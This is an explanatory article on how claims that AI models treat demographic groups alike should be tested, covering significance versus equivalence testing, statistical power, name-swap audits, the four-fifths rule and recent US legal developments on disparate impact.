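# Equivalence testing and practical significance in claims that AI models treat groups alike

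## What it means to say a model treats groups alike

A parity claim is a statement that an AI model treats two or more groups alike on a stated measure, such as the rate at which it shortlists men and women or refuses requests from Black and White users. Developers make such claims about their own products, and outside researchers make them about products they have tested. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) reported no difference in overall answer quality between users whose names suggest different genders, races or ethnicities. Significance testing checks whether chance alone could plausibly have produced an observed gap, while equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out a gap larger than a stated size. A gap is practically significant if it is large enough to matter, whether or not chance could explain it.

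People often conclude that a model treats groups alike because a test found no significant difference between them, or that it treats them alike in practice because the difference, though statistically significant, is small.

For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 language models choose one person from a pair for outcomes such as a layoff or an eviction. When the people differed in ethnicity, no model's choices differed significantly between groups, and Rozado called the selection rates similar. When they differed in gender, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time and the woman 48.7%. With 23,991 decisions, this gap was statistically significant, but Rozado judged it "mostly inconsequential".

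Reviews can also treat a non-significant result as evidence of parity. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counts studies that reported no significant difference among those with limited or no evidence of racial bias. By contrast, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) warned against dismissing small differences in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*. They added race and sex labels to prompts about dental X-rays and found significant shifts, all smaller than 6% of one step on the clinical scales. They thought clinicians would not notice some of these shifts in a single case, but that the shifts could add up across a population.

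### What a parity claim has to specify

Data can contradict a parity claim only if the claim specifies the groups, the measure, the population of inputs, and the margin, which is the largest disparity that still counts as equal treatment. Disparity here means the true gap between the groups, which a study can only estimate.

Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, specified the groups, measure, inputs and margin for a detector of AI-generated speech. They compared male with female speakers, speakers under 40 with older ones, and speakers from east and west of the Mississippi. They measured the share of recordings that the detector classified correctly as real or fake. The inputs were 10,240 recordings in US English, half of them voice clones, and the margin was two percentage points in either direction, at 99% confidence. Three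 of the four authors work for Resemble AI, which makes the detector, but a sceptic can at least tell what result would have defeated the claim. OpenAI's announcement gives groups, measures and a population of inputs but no margin, so a reader cannot tell how large a gap in quality would have counted against OpenAI's claim.

The choice of measure needs particular care because a model can treat groups alike on one measure and differently on another. For decisions, the usual measure is the selection rate, the share of each group that gets the interview or the loan. Error rates require a correct answer to check the model against. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, collect the formal definitions. Demographic parity holds when two groups' selection rates differ by no more than a tolerance ε, which is an equivalence margin.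 Equality of opportunity applies the same tolerance only among people who merit a positive decision, such as borrowers who would repay. Equalised odds compares the groups twice, once among those people and once among everyone else. Bian and You stress that these measures often conflict.

Müller and colleagues concluded that the detector recognises a man's real voice as reliably as a woman's. But their comparison pooled real and cloned recordings, so similar overall accuracy could hide more false alarms for one sex and more missed fakes for the other.

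For chatbots, researchers compare answer quality or refusal rates. For preference training, they can compare scores from a reward model, which rates answers as a stand-in for human preferences while a language model is being trained. Here too, equal results on one measure do not establish equal results on another. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of career advice from GPT-4 and LLaMA, found equal access to answers across identities but systematic disparities in the quality of the interaction. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) left refusals out of its bias scores and reported them separately. Separate reporting is sensible because a model could appear even-handed on the cases it scores while refusing more often for one group.

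A parity claim should probably also include a model version and a date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated an audit of one dated version of GPT-4.1 after exactly a year. The model's advantage for people with an elite education, measured in euros invested, fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. No single change remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the evidence of drift comes from the overall pattern. Still, the dated version name evidently did not guarantee that the old result still held.

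### Comparing real outcomes and swapping names

An outcome comparison takes real people, or records of them, and compares what happened to each group. A name-swap audit takes otherwise identical inputs, changes only the name that signals group membership, and compares the model's responses. (Some audits swap an explicit label instead, on the same logic.)

Pain care offers an example of each. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study of emergency departments in which men and women had similar pain scores, but 60% of the women and 67% of the men received any pain relief, and 45% of the women and 56% of the men received an opioid. These differences in actual care do not show why they occurred, because clinicians may have responded to the patient's sex, or the men and women may have arrived with different injuries. Young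 and Matthews ran swaps on language models. They presented each case under eight identities, combining four races and two sexes, and compared the results for each identity with those for a White man, using the same case and random seed. Because the rest of the prompt was fixed, a systematic gap can only come from the identity cue.

The swap design comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that fictitious résumés with different racially suggestive names drew substantially different callback rates, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) recounts. The method takes less work with language models. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put 12 profiles under 40 names each in hiring, lending and medical triage, for 480 files per domain.

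What does a swap estimate? *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the target of such audits as the causal effect of race on the interview outcome. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that there is more than one such effect. Write $y(z, v)$ for the decision on a file with race $z$ and other features $v$. The usual swap estimates

$$y(1, v) - y(0, v),$$

with everything but race held equal. One can also estimate $y(1, v) - y(0, v')$, where the other features differ in the way they differ between the groups in society. Leavitt's example is a prosecutor who reads arrest files. The first contrast puts a Black and a White arrestee in the same neighbourhood; the second might put the Black arrestee in Brownsville, a low-income part of Brooklyn, and the White arrestee on the Upper East Side. Both are causal effects on one decision-maker, and they can disagree.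 When Leavitt reanalysed a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no preference for a Hispanic candidate on the all-else-equal effect and a clear one on the other.

A model can pass a swap test and still produce unequal outcomes. A model that ignores names entirely will select two groups at different rates if their applications differ on something it does use. Rozado concedes that real university applications from men and women may describe accomplishments differently, in ways his synthetic documents do not reproduce.

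A swap also tests only one signal of group membership, so a name-swap audit supports a parity claim only about names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, signalled race and gender through names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million prompts. The shifts in response for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when both groups were signalled by the same type of cue, but the shifts for a single group correlated at about 0.66 across different types of cue. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, answers appeared more favourable to Black users under some cues and less favourable under others.

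### Gaps, chance and power

Suppose a researcher gives a screening model 800 résumés with randomly assigned names, 400 typical of group A and 400 typical of group B. The model shortlists 200 of the group A résumés (50%) and 184 of the group B résumés (46%). The selection rates differ by 4 percentage points. Their ratio is 46/50, or 0.92, which is also group B's impact ratio because group A has the highest selection rate.

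The difference and the ratio tend to give a similar impression when an outcome is common, but they can give different impressions when it is rare. In the audit by Saravi and colleagues, adding a demographic label changed GPT-5.4's advice on further imaging in 2.4% of cases for Black patients and in 0.9% to 1.3% for the other groups. The difference is at most 1.5 percentage points, but the ratio is roughly two to one.

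Another 800 résumés would give a somewhat different gap. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically move from one such sample to the next. For a difference between two proportions it is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{m} + \frac{b(1-b)}{n}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the observed rates of groups A and B, and $m$ and $n$ are their numbers of cases. Here it comes to 3.5 points. Some of this variation comes from which résumés happened to land in which group, and some from the model itself: Young and Matthews cite a clinical agent that changed its action in 8.7% of pairs of runs on an unchanged prompt. The formula also assumes independent cases. When the same résumé goes out under both names, the analysis should use the pairs, which usually shrinks the error.

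A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, in this case from −2.9 to +10.9 points. If many researchers repeated the study, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true disparity. This interval includes both zero and a ten-point penalty for group B.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true disparity were zero. Here it is about 0.26, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not significant. This does not mean that there is a 26% chance of no disparity. People often make this mistake, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training. *Equivalence testing*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, points out that a significance test never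 yields positive evidence that an effect is exactly zero.

A significance test gives a false positive when its result is significant but no disparity exists, and a false negative when its result is not significant but a disparity does exist. The 0.05 threshold limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. (The same terms describe a model's own mistakes, such as flagging a real voice as fake, which are a separate matter.) Power is the probability that a test reaches its positive conclusion when that conclusion is true. If the true disparity in the example were 4 points, a study of this size would find it significant only about one time in five. The study's minimum detectable effect, the disparity at which power reaches the customary 80%, is about 10 points.

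If the model instead screens 40,000 résumés per group and shortlists 50% of one group and 49% of the other, the standard error falls to 0.35 points, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, and the p-value is about 0.005. This gap is statistically significant, even though it is a quarter the size of the earlier gap, which was not.

Scores and ratings have no natural unit like the percentage point, so researchers often divide the difference in means by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. The result is Cohen's d. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on a five-point scale, a d of 0.04. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies these cut-offs. Two values of d are comparable only if they use the same divisor, which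 varies between studies. The police-dispatch audit used the pooled spread of the two sets of scores, while *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* divided the average disparity by the spread of the disparities.

Effect size and power together show how large a difference a null result could miss. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT write 30 pairs of reference letters for would-be surgeons, changing only the name and pronouns. They found some significant differences in wording, but none in length or in four summary scores, and described the letters as having "overarching structural parity". On one of the scores, a measure of formal, analytical language, the men's letters averaged 78.2 and the women's 75.5, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (p = 0.112). The researchers calculated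 that the study had 80% power only for effect sizes of 0.529 or more.

### Three views of when "alike" follows

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about when a parity claim is justified. Some hold that researchers may say a model treats groups alike if a properly conducted test finds no statistically significant gap. Others would disregard small differences, significant or not, that stay within an accepted threshold, such as the four-fifths rule's minimum impact ratio of 0.8. The most demanding view is that anyone who claims equal treatment must show, usually with a procedure called two one-sided tests (TOST), that the data rule out a disparity beyond a stated margin.

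## The view that no significant difference is enough

An audit of an even-handed model will almost always show some gap. Suppose a model approves exactly 60% of each of two groups, and an auditor checks 200 cases per group. In about a third of such audits, the observed rates will differ by five percentage points or more by chance. Treating every gap of that size as bias would wrongly flag many fair models. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) object on this ground to fairness metrics that count any non-zero value as unfair. They want auditors to weigh the strength of the evidence before concluding that a model is biased.

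A test against zero also avoids an argument about margins. Equal treatment, taken literally, means a disparity of zero, whereas a margin of two points or a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 needs a separate defence, and an interested party may choose it. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2022), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, recommend replacing "ad-hoc rules" such as the four-fifths rule with significance tests. They add that a test lets the auditor set in advance the probability of wrongly calling a model unfair, usually at 5%. Testing against zero also fits US lending law, under which a plaintiff must first show that a practice had a disparate impact. A draft rule in Colorado ends testing if the result is not significant.

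### Tests built on exact parity

A permutation test estimates how large a gap between groups chance alone would produce. The auditor computes the real gap, for instance in false negative rates (the share of qualified applicants the model turns down), then shuffles the group labels at random and recomputes the gap, perhaps a thousand times. If the real gap is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor rejects the hypothesis of parity.

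Plain shuffling can find a disparity too often when none exists, because it tests whether the two groups are identical in every respect, and real groups seldom are. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a model that missed 10% of the qualified cases in both groups, where 80% of group A but only 20% of group B were qualified. With 200 cases per group, plain shuffling rejected parity 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When they divided each gap by its standard error before comparing, the rate fell to 4.9%.

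Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, instead measure how far the data are from parity. They calculate the smallest total change to people's recorded features that would flip enough of the model's decisions to equalise the groups exactly. People close to the model's cut-off need the smallest changes. If the total is larger than chance would explain, they reject parity. This method can test several conditions at once, such as the two that make up equalised odds, which a comparison of two averages cannot.

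Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, go furthest in turning a test of this kind into a verdict. Their method starts by giving each of the $n$ records in the data an equal weight of $1/n$. It then finds the weights $p_i$ closest to equal under which the disparity would be exactly zero, and computes

$$\ell = -2\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log(n\,p_i).$$

If the disparity in the data is already zero, the weights stay equal and $\ell$ is 0. $\ell$ grows as the weights have to become more uneven, and a larger $\ell$ means the data are harder to reconcile with parity. When parity really holds, $\ell$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, which yields a p-value and a confidence interval for the disparity. The model fails if zero lies outside the 95% interval; otherwise, Tang and colleagues issue a "certificate of fairness".

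Tang and colleagues' 95% intervals performed well in simulations with 2,000 records and two groups. They contained the true values about 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a rival method based on resampling the data. The problem is the inference from these intervals to the certificate's conclusion.

### From "not rejected" to "fair"

The 5% limit covers only false accusations. It puts no limit on how often a model with a disparity passes.

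Suppose the true approval rates are 60% and 55%, and the auditor again has 200 cases per group. The standard error of the gap is about 4.9 points, so a result is significant only if the observed gap reaches about 9.7 points. With a true gap of five points, this happens about 17% of the time. The other 83% of audits find no significant difference, and a rule like Tang and colleagues' would certify the model in every one of them. A model with no disparity would pass 95% of the time, so a pass barely helps to tell the two models apart.

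Smaller samples make a pass more likely. The model with the five-point gap passes 92% of the time with 50 cases per group, 38% with 1,000, and about 0.1% with 5,000. An audit so small that it carries almost no information will pass about 95% of models, regardless of how they treat the groups.

Noisy measurement also makes a real gap easier to miss. Suppose answers to two groups of users differ in quality by 0.3 points, the standard deviation within each group is 1 point, and the auditor rates 100 answers per group. The test misses the gap 44% of the time. If an erratic grader adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the test misses the gap 68% of the time. Mislabelled outcomes shrink the measured gap itself. In the approval example, a grader that mislabels one case in five at random would turn rates of 60% and 55% into 56% and 53%, and the chance of a pass would rise from 83%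 to 91%.

Accepting the lack of a significant difference as evidence of equal treatment creates a bad incentive. A developer is more likely to get a favourable verdict by testing few cases with a crude measure, because a thorough audit is more likely to find a disparity that has to be reported. Even developers acting in good faith may run small audits because they cost less.

The choice of test, like a small sample, can cause an audit to miss a real difference. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated a model whose errors depended heavily on a personal attribute. The permutation test from FairTest, an existing audit tool, rejected the hypothesis that errors and attribute were independent only 1% of the time. Their own corrected test rejected it 5% of the time, the rate expected if there were no dependence. They acknowledge that their test has little power in this setting and recommend a different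 statistic for detecting such dependence. Even with the corrected test, an auditor who took non-rejection to mean the model was fair would have cleared it about 95% of the time.

In their audit, for example, Hurlin and colleagues trained six credit-scoring models on 1,000 German loans, 310 of them to women and 690 to men. When they left gender out of the inputs, five models passed every test, and the researchers described most of the models as fair. One of the five, a logistic regression, passed the test of equal approval rates with a p-value of 0.073. The reported error rates imply that it approved 700 of the 1,000 applicants, and from that one can calculate that its approval rates for men and women differed by about 5.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 12 points. The sixth model, a neural network, failed with a calculated gap of about 7.8 points. The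 gaps for the "fair" logistic regression and the "unfair" neural network therefore differ by only about two points, which a sample of this size could easily produce by chance.

Hurlin and colleagues also noticed that their results seemed to contradict a theorem. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted risks match actual default rates, the theorem allows it to satisfy at most one of three common definitions of fairness. Most of their models passed tests of all three. They explain that the theorem concerns the true rates, and that a test on a finite sample can easily fail to reject several hypotheses that cannot all be true. This explanation is right, but it weakens the case for calling the models fair. If the theorem's conditions hold here, at least two of the three hypotheses are false for every model that passed all three tests.

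A single test result can also depend on which records the auditor happens to draw. Si and colleagues randomly split a dataset into training and test portions 1,000 times, each time training a standard classifier and testing it for equality of opportunity. On their Drug dataset, the test rejected parity in 30% of the splits. If parity held, the test should reject it only about 5% of the time, so this suggests a disparity. Yet an auditor with one split would most likely have found no significant difference. Si and colleagues compared rejection rates across all the splits, which is much more informative than a single test.

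Dividing people into finer groups has a similar effect, because each group then has fewer cases. Tang and colleagues examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants it rated as higher risk, the share who reoffended was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for White ones (a 95% interval). They then split the Black defendants by age and sex and called the predictions "parity-consistent" for several of the subgroups. Some of those subgroups may have smaller disparities, but a subgroup also gets that label if its interval includes zero only because the interval is wide.

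### The warning from medicine

Medical researchers ran into this problem decades earlier. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note in the *British Medical Journal*, is the classic statement of it. Altman and Bland objected to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference, because the word implies that the trial has shown the treatments to be equally good. The complaint was already familiar, and they cited a 1985 proposal to outlaw the term. They also cited a survey of 71 trials without significant results, only 30% of which were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

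Their main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. This gave the trial a 5% chance of finding a significant difference if the treatments differed by the amount the researchers considered clinically worthwhile. They still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

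Such mistakes can be harmful. When researchers pooled 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs (mostly streptokinase) for heart attack patients, they found that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had reached significance individually, and Altman and Bland blame this for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value. A consistent disparity in AI models could go unnoticed in the same way if small audits each found no significant difference and nobody combined them.

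Altman and Bland considered it usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but they doubted that a lack of evidence could justify inaction where public health was at stake. The burden of proof can also vary in audits of AI models. A 5% limit on false accusations is a sensible rule for deciding when to accuse a developer of bias. But users may rely on a claim that a model treats groups alike, so that claim needs positive evidence too. An auditor who finds no significant difference in a small study can report that the study was inconclusive.

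### When the study had high power

Defenders of the view can reply that all these examples involve weak studies. If a study had an excellent chance of detecting any gap that matters and still found no significant difference, the result is evidence of parity.

This is true, and Hurlin and colleagues make the argument about their second dataset, which covers credit card clients in Taiwan. Most of the models again passed, and Hurlin and colleagues say low power cannot be the reason because the dataset has 30,000 observations. The tests, however, used 8,575 clients. If about 60% of these were women, as in the full dataset, and the models approved 80% to 90% of clients, the tests had 80% power to detect gaps in approval rates of roughly 2 to 2.5 points. This makes a ten-point gap very hard to believe. But Hurlin and colleagues do not say whether a two-point gap would matter, or what size of gap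 would, so a reader cannot judge whether the power was high enough.

Power depends on the size of the true gap. The study with 200 cases per group has 17% power if the true rates are 60% and 55%, about 52% if they are 60% and 50%, and about 86% if they are 60% and 45%. Whether it counts as a high-power study therefore depends on which of these gaps it needed to detect. DiCiccio and colleagues' method for planning a sample also starts with a minimum difference that the auditor wants to detect. That minimum is, in effect, the smallest effect size of interest (the smallest disparity that would matter in practice), which is the usual basis for an equivalence margin.

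Under this reply, someone has to choose a margin, so testing against zero loses its main attraction. In practice, the sample size was already setting the margin. A five-point gap usually passes with 200 cases per group, while a one-point gap will usually fail with 40,000 per group, even if everyone agrees that it is harmless.

Adding a tolerance is not enough if the null hypothesis is still that the model is within it. Si and colleagues offer a version of their test with a tolerance, and Tang and colleagues use a tolerance of one percentage point when they flag particular groups in the COMPAS data. In both cases the auditor has to prove that the disparity exceeds the tolerance, so a model passes even more easily than it would with no tolerance. With 200 cases per group and a tolerance of five points, a model with true rates of 60% and 50% would pass about three times in four, even though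 its gap is twice the tolerance.

A non-significant result can fail to rule out a gap that matters, even when the study had high power to detect that gap. Suppose an auditor decides that a five-point gap would matter and collects 1,530 cases per group, enough for the usual 80% power when the true rates are 60% and 55%. The observed gap is 3.4 points, with a p-value of 0.057. The result is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 6.9 points, which includes both zero and the five-point gap that the auditor set out to exclude.

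## The view that small differences can be disregarded

Almost any gap becomes statistically significant if the auditor collects enough data. The slight preference for men that Rozado found was significant over nearly 24,000 decisions, but the same split over 2,000 decisions would have had a p-value of about 0.25.

Very large audits are cheap to run on language models. In an audit the size of Tonneau and colleagues', split evenly between two groups, a difference of about 0.05 percentage points in a rate near 50% would be statistically significant. A true disparity of exactly zero is also unlikely. Names hint at age, region and class as well as race or sex, and a model that processes every word of its prompt will probably react to some of these hints, if only slightly. Real applicants differ in many more ways. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel made a similar observation about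 hiring in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which describes virtually every employment practice as having some adverse impact on some protected group. If that is right, every model will fail a test against zero once the audit is large enough, and a significant result mostly shows that the auditor had a lot of data.

People who hold the second view therefore judge the size of a difference separately, against a fixed threshold. Unlike testing against zero, this gives developers no reason to keep an audit small, because more data brings the estimate closer to the truth and makes a model with a harmless gap more likely to pass.

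### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold, the four-fifths rule, comes from US employment law. It treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 120 of 400 White applicants (30%), 56 of 200 Hispanic applicants (28%) and 66 of 300 Black applicants (22%). The White rate is the highest, so the Hispanic impact ratio is 28/30, or 0.93, and the Black impact ratio is 22/30, or 0.73. The tool fails because the Black ratio is below 0.8. If it had shortlisted six more Black applicants, their rate would have been 24% and their ratio exactly 0.8.

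The Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed employment discrimination but left it unclear whether employers could go on using tests that screened out more Black applicants than White ones. Raghavan and Kim's *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* recounts that several federal agencies wrote conflicting guidance. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Justice Department, agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines required employers to validate a test, by showing through a technical study that it was related to the job, only if the test had an adverse impact. The agencies needed a quick way to identify such tests, and they chose the four-fifths ratio.

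The Guidelines treated the 0.8 threshold as a "rule of thumb". A ratio above it could still count as adverse impact if the gap was both statistically and practically significant, and one below it might not count if the numbers were small or a recruitment drive had changed who applied. The rule was also not meant for resolving individual complaints.

The exception for recruitment matters because encouraging more women to apply can lower an employer's impact ratio. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 1. The next year it treats these applicants the same way, but also encourages another 100 women to apply, many of them with less experience, and selects 20 of them. It has now selected 70 of 200 women, or 35%, and the ratio has fallen to 0.7, although the employer chose more women than before.

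### The rule's legal status

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the EEOC's chair that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion concerns disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can break the law with a neutral practice that disadvantages one group more than others, even unintentionally. According to the opinion, this liability pushes employers to monitor the racial balance of their results and adjust decisions to improve it, which is itself racial discrimination. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case. White firefighters in New Haven had outperformed others on a promotion exam. The fire department could keep the results and risk a disparate-impact claim, or discard them because of the racial gap and deny promotions to people who had earned them.

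The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to uncover probable intentional discrimination. An employer would have to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures are related to the job. A plaintiff would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well and has less disparate impact.

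Much of the opinion's criticism of the Guidelines is about validation. By the opinion's count, one type of validation study alone has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The opinion's position is that a gap of any size, taken alone, does not establish a violation, so its objection would apply equally to a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9. It contains no argument that 0.8 is too strict or too lenient, and a developer therefore cannot use it to show that a gap is small.

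The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, and does not bind the courts. But federal agencies have started to act on it. In July 2026 OPM, the federal government's personnel office, issued an interim rule removing references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

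The National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims after rescission, because those claims rest on the statute. It also notes that the EEOC says in its entry that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. Calculating an impact ratio for real applicants requires records of their race, ethnicity and sex, which employers must keep under a separate requirement. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reported that the White House had extended that requirement to June 30, 2029, though the EEOC has also announced plans to propose ending it.

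### Two rules for algorithms

In 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator drafted a rule under which life insurers that use algorithms would have to look further into a gap between groups only if it was both statistically significant (p < 0.05) and at least five percentage points. Testing would end if the gap was smaller than that, even if it was significant.

Which of the two conditions matters depends on how many applicants an insurer has. If an insurer approves about 80% of applicants and has about 500 in each group, an observed gap must be about five points to be significant. With fewer applicants, every significant gap already exceeds five points, so the size threshold has no effect. With 100 applicants per group, the gap must be about 12 points, and a model that approves 80% of one group and 70% of the other would avoid further testing more than six times in ten.

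With many more applicants, the five-point threshold decides the result. An insurer with 20,000 applicants per group and true approval rates of 80% and 76% would almost always pass, although the second group would receive about 800 fewer approvals. The regulator may have good reasons to tolerate that. But "no further testing" can mean either that a large insurer has evidence of a small gap, measured at four points, or that a small insurer has too little data to tell whether its gap is zero or ten points.

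New York City took another approach with Local Law 144, which covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and must publish the results. The law sets no passing ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool. Readers who want to judge whether a ratio is acceptable have to choose their own threshold, and four-fifths is the familiar one.

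Many hiring tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the city's rules define a group's rate as the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample. This can make a gap look smaller than it will be in use. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve, and the smaller group's average is 0.2 standard deviations lower, a small effect by convention. If the larger group makes up nearly all the sample, about 50% of it scores above the median, compared with 42% of the smaller group. The ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule. But an employer that interviews only the top-scoring 5% would interview 5% of the larger group and about 3.3% of the smaller one, a ratio of about 0.65, which fails. The same difference in scores can therefore pass or fail depending on how selective the employer is.

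The rules also let auditors leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report its numbers. The exemption is meant to avoid ratios based on a handful of people, but a group's share of the data doesn't determine how many people are in it. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900, whose selection rate has a standard error of little more than one percentage point. In a pool of 400, a group of ten would stay in, with a standard error of up to 16 points.

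### Whether the law requires a large gap

A disparate-impact case under Title VII has three stages. First, the plaintiff must show that a practice has a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative. US courts disagree about whether a gap must be large, as well as statistically significant, to pass the first stage.

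In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court described the first stage of a disparate-impact case as essentially "a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity". This could require only statistical significance, or also a disparity of some minimum size. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether size matters. In 1993, the Fifth Circuit dismissed a 4.5% difference in selection rates as trivial. In 2014, in *Jones v. City of Boston*, the First Circuit accepted a 1% difference as sufficient. That case concerned a hair-based drug test, which nearly all of Boston's police officers passed, whatever their race.

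Tobia's *Disparate Statistics*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2017, cited a count in which three federal appeals courts opposed any requirement of practical significance, six endorsed one, and three had no clear precedent. Tobia cautioned that the split might be narrower than this suggests, because courts sometimes use "practical significance" to mean that a gap is large enough to matter and sometimes to mean that the statistics are good evidence that a real gap exists. Some of the six courts may have been concerned only with the second.

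The distinction between confidence and magnitude is also useful outside the courts. We can be confident that a one-point gap measured on 100,000 people per group is real, but it is small. A ten-point gap between two groups of ten people is large, but it is very weak evidence of a real difference. Someone who dismisses both gaps as "not practically significant" is judging the first too small to matter and the second too uncertain, and only the first judgement supports a claim that the groups are treated alike.

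Tobia argues that no discriminatory impact is too small to count at the first stage, because an employer has no good reason to keep a practice it doesn't need if that practice disadvantages a protected group even slightly. He would let courts consider magnitude at the second stage, when the employer defends the practice as necessary for the job. The Office of Legal Counsel would make the second stage so easy to satisfy that an employer could usually keep a practice with a plausible connection to the job, even if it produced a large gap.

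Tobia's argument is fairly persuasive for litigation, because the first stage only requires the employer to explain itself. It is less persuasive for parity claims, which have no later stage at which a developer can justify a gap. If any detectable gap refuted a parity claim, a large enough audit would refute every such claim, and the term "parity" would be of little use, so some tolerance seems unavoidable. But the courts that require a large gap are deciding whether a plaintiff has proved enough to proceed, and rejecting a case is not a finding that the employer treated the groups alike.

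### Estimates near the threshold

The true gap may exceed the threshold even when the observed gap does not. Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each select 30% of men and 20% of women, for an impact ratio of 0.67. One firm chose from 100 men and 100 women, and the other from ten of each. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown adverse impact against men. Even the larger firm's gap is inconclusive, since its p-value is about 0.10.

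The same uncertainty affects models that pass. Suppose a model selects 50% of one group and 35% of another in the long run, a true ratio of 0.7, and an auditor examines 50 cases from each. The observed ratio will be 0.8 or higher about 29% of the time. A model that selects exactly 50% of both groups will fall below 0.8, in either direction, about 26% of the time. At this sample size, the four-fifths rule does little to distinguish the two models.

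Defenders can reasonably reply that they developed the view for large samples, where sampling error hardly matters. In the earlier example of a one-point gap with 40,000 résumés per group, the confidence interval ran only from 0.3 to 1.7 points. Anyone who has decided that gaps below five points are harmless can disregard this one, even though it is statistically significant. But they need the interval as well as the estimate to show that the gap is small. Here the whole interval lies below five points, whereas an auditor who found the same one-point gap with 50 cases per group would have an interval extending well beyond five points.

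### Ratios and differences

Suppose software that detects cheating in online exams wrongly accuses 2% of honest students in one group and 1% in another. Most people would call a difference of one percentage point small, but they would not say the same of a two-to-one ratio. A developer could also describe the same performance by reporting that the software correctly clears 98% and 99% of honest students, a ratio of 0.99.

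A fixed ratio permits a large difference when rates are high and only a small one when they are low. If the most selected group has a rate of 90%, another group can be 18 points lower and still satisfy the four-fifths rule. If the top rate is 1%, the rule allows a shortfall of only a fifth of a point. A fixed difference has the opposite weakness, since a five-point threshold would let a model select 5% of one group and almost nobody from another. The same model can therefore pass one threshold and fail the other.

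| Selection rates of the two groups | Difference | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Five-point threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 74% | 16 points | 0.82 | Passes | Fails |
| 50% and 42% | 8 points | 0.84 | Passes | Fails |
| 10% and 7% | 3 points | 0.70 | Fails | Passes |
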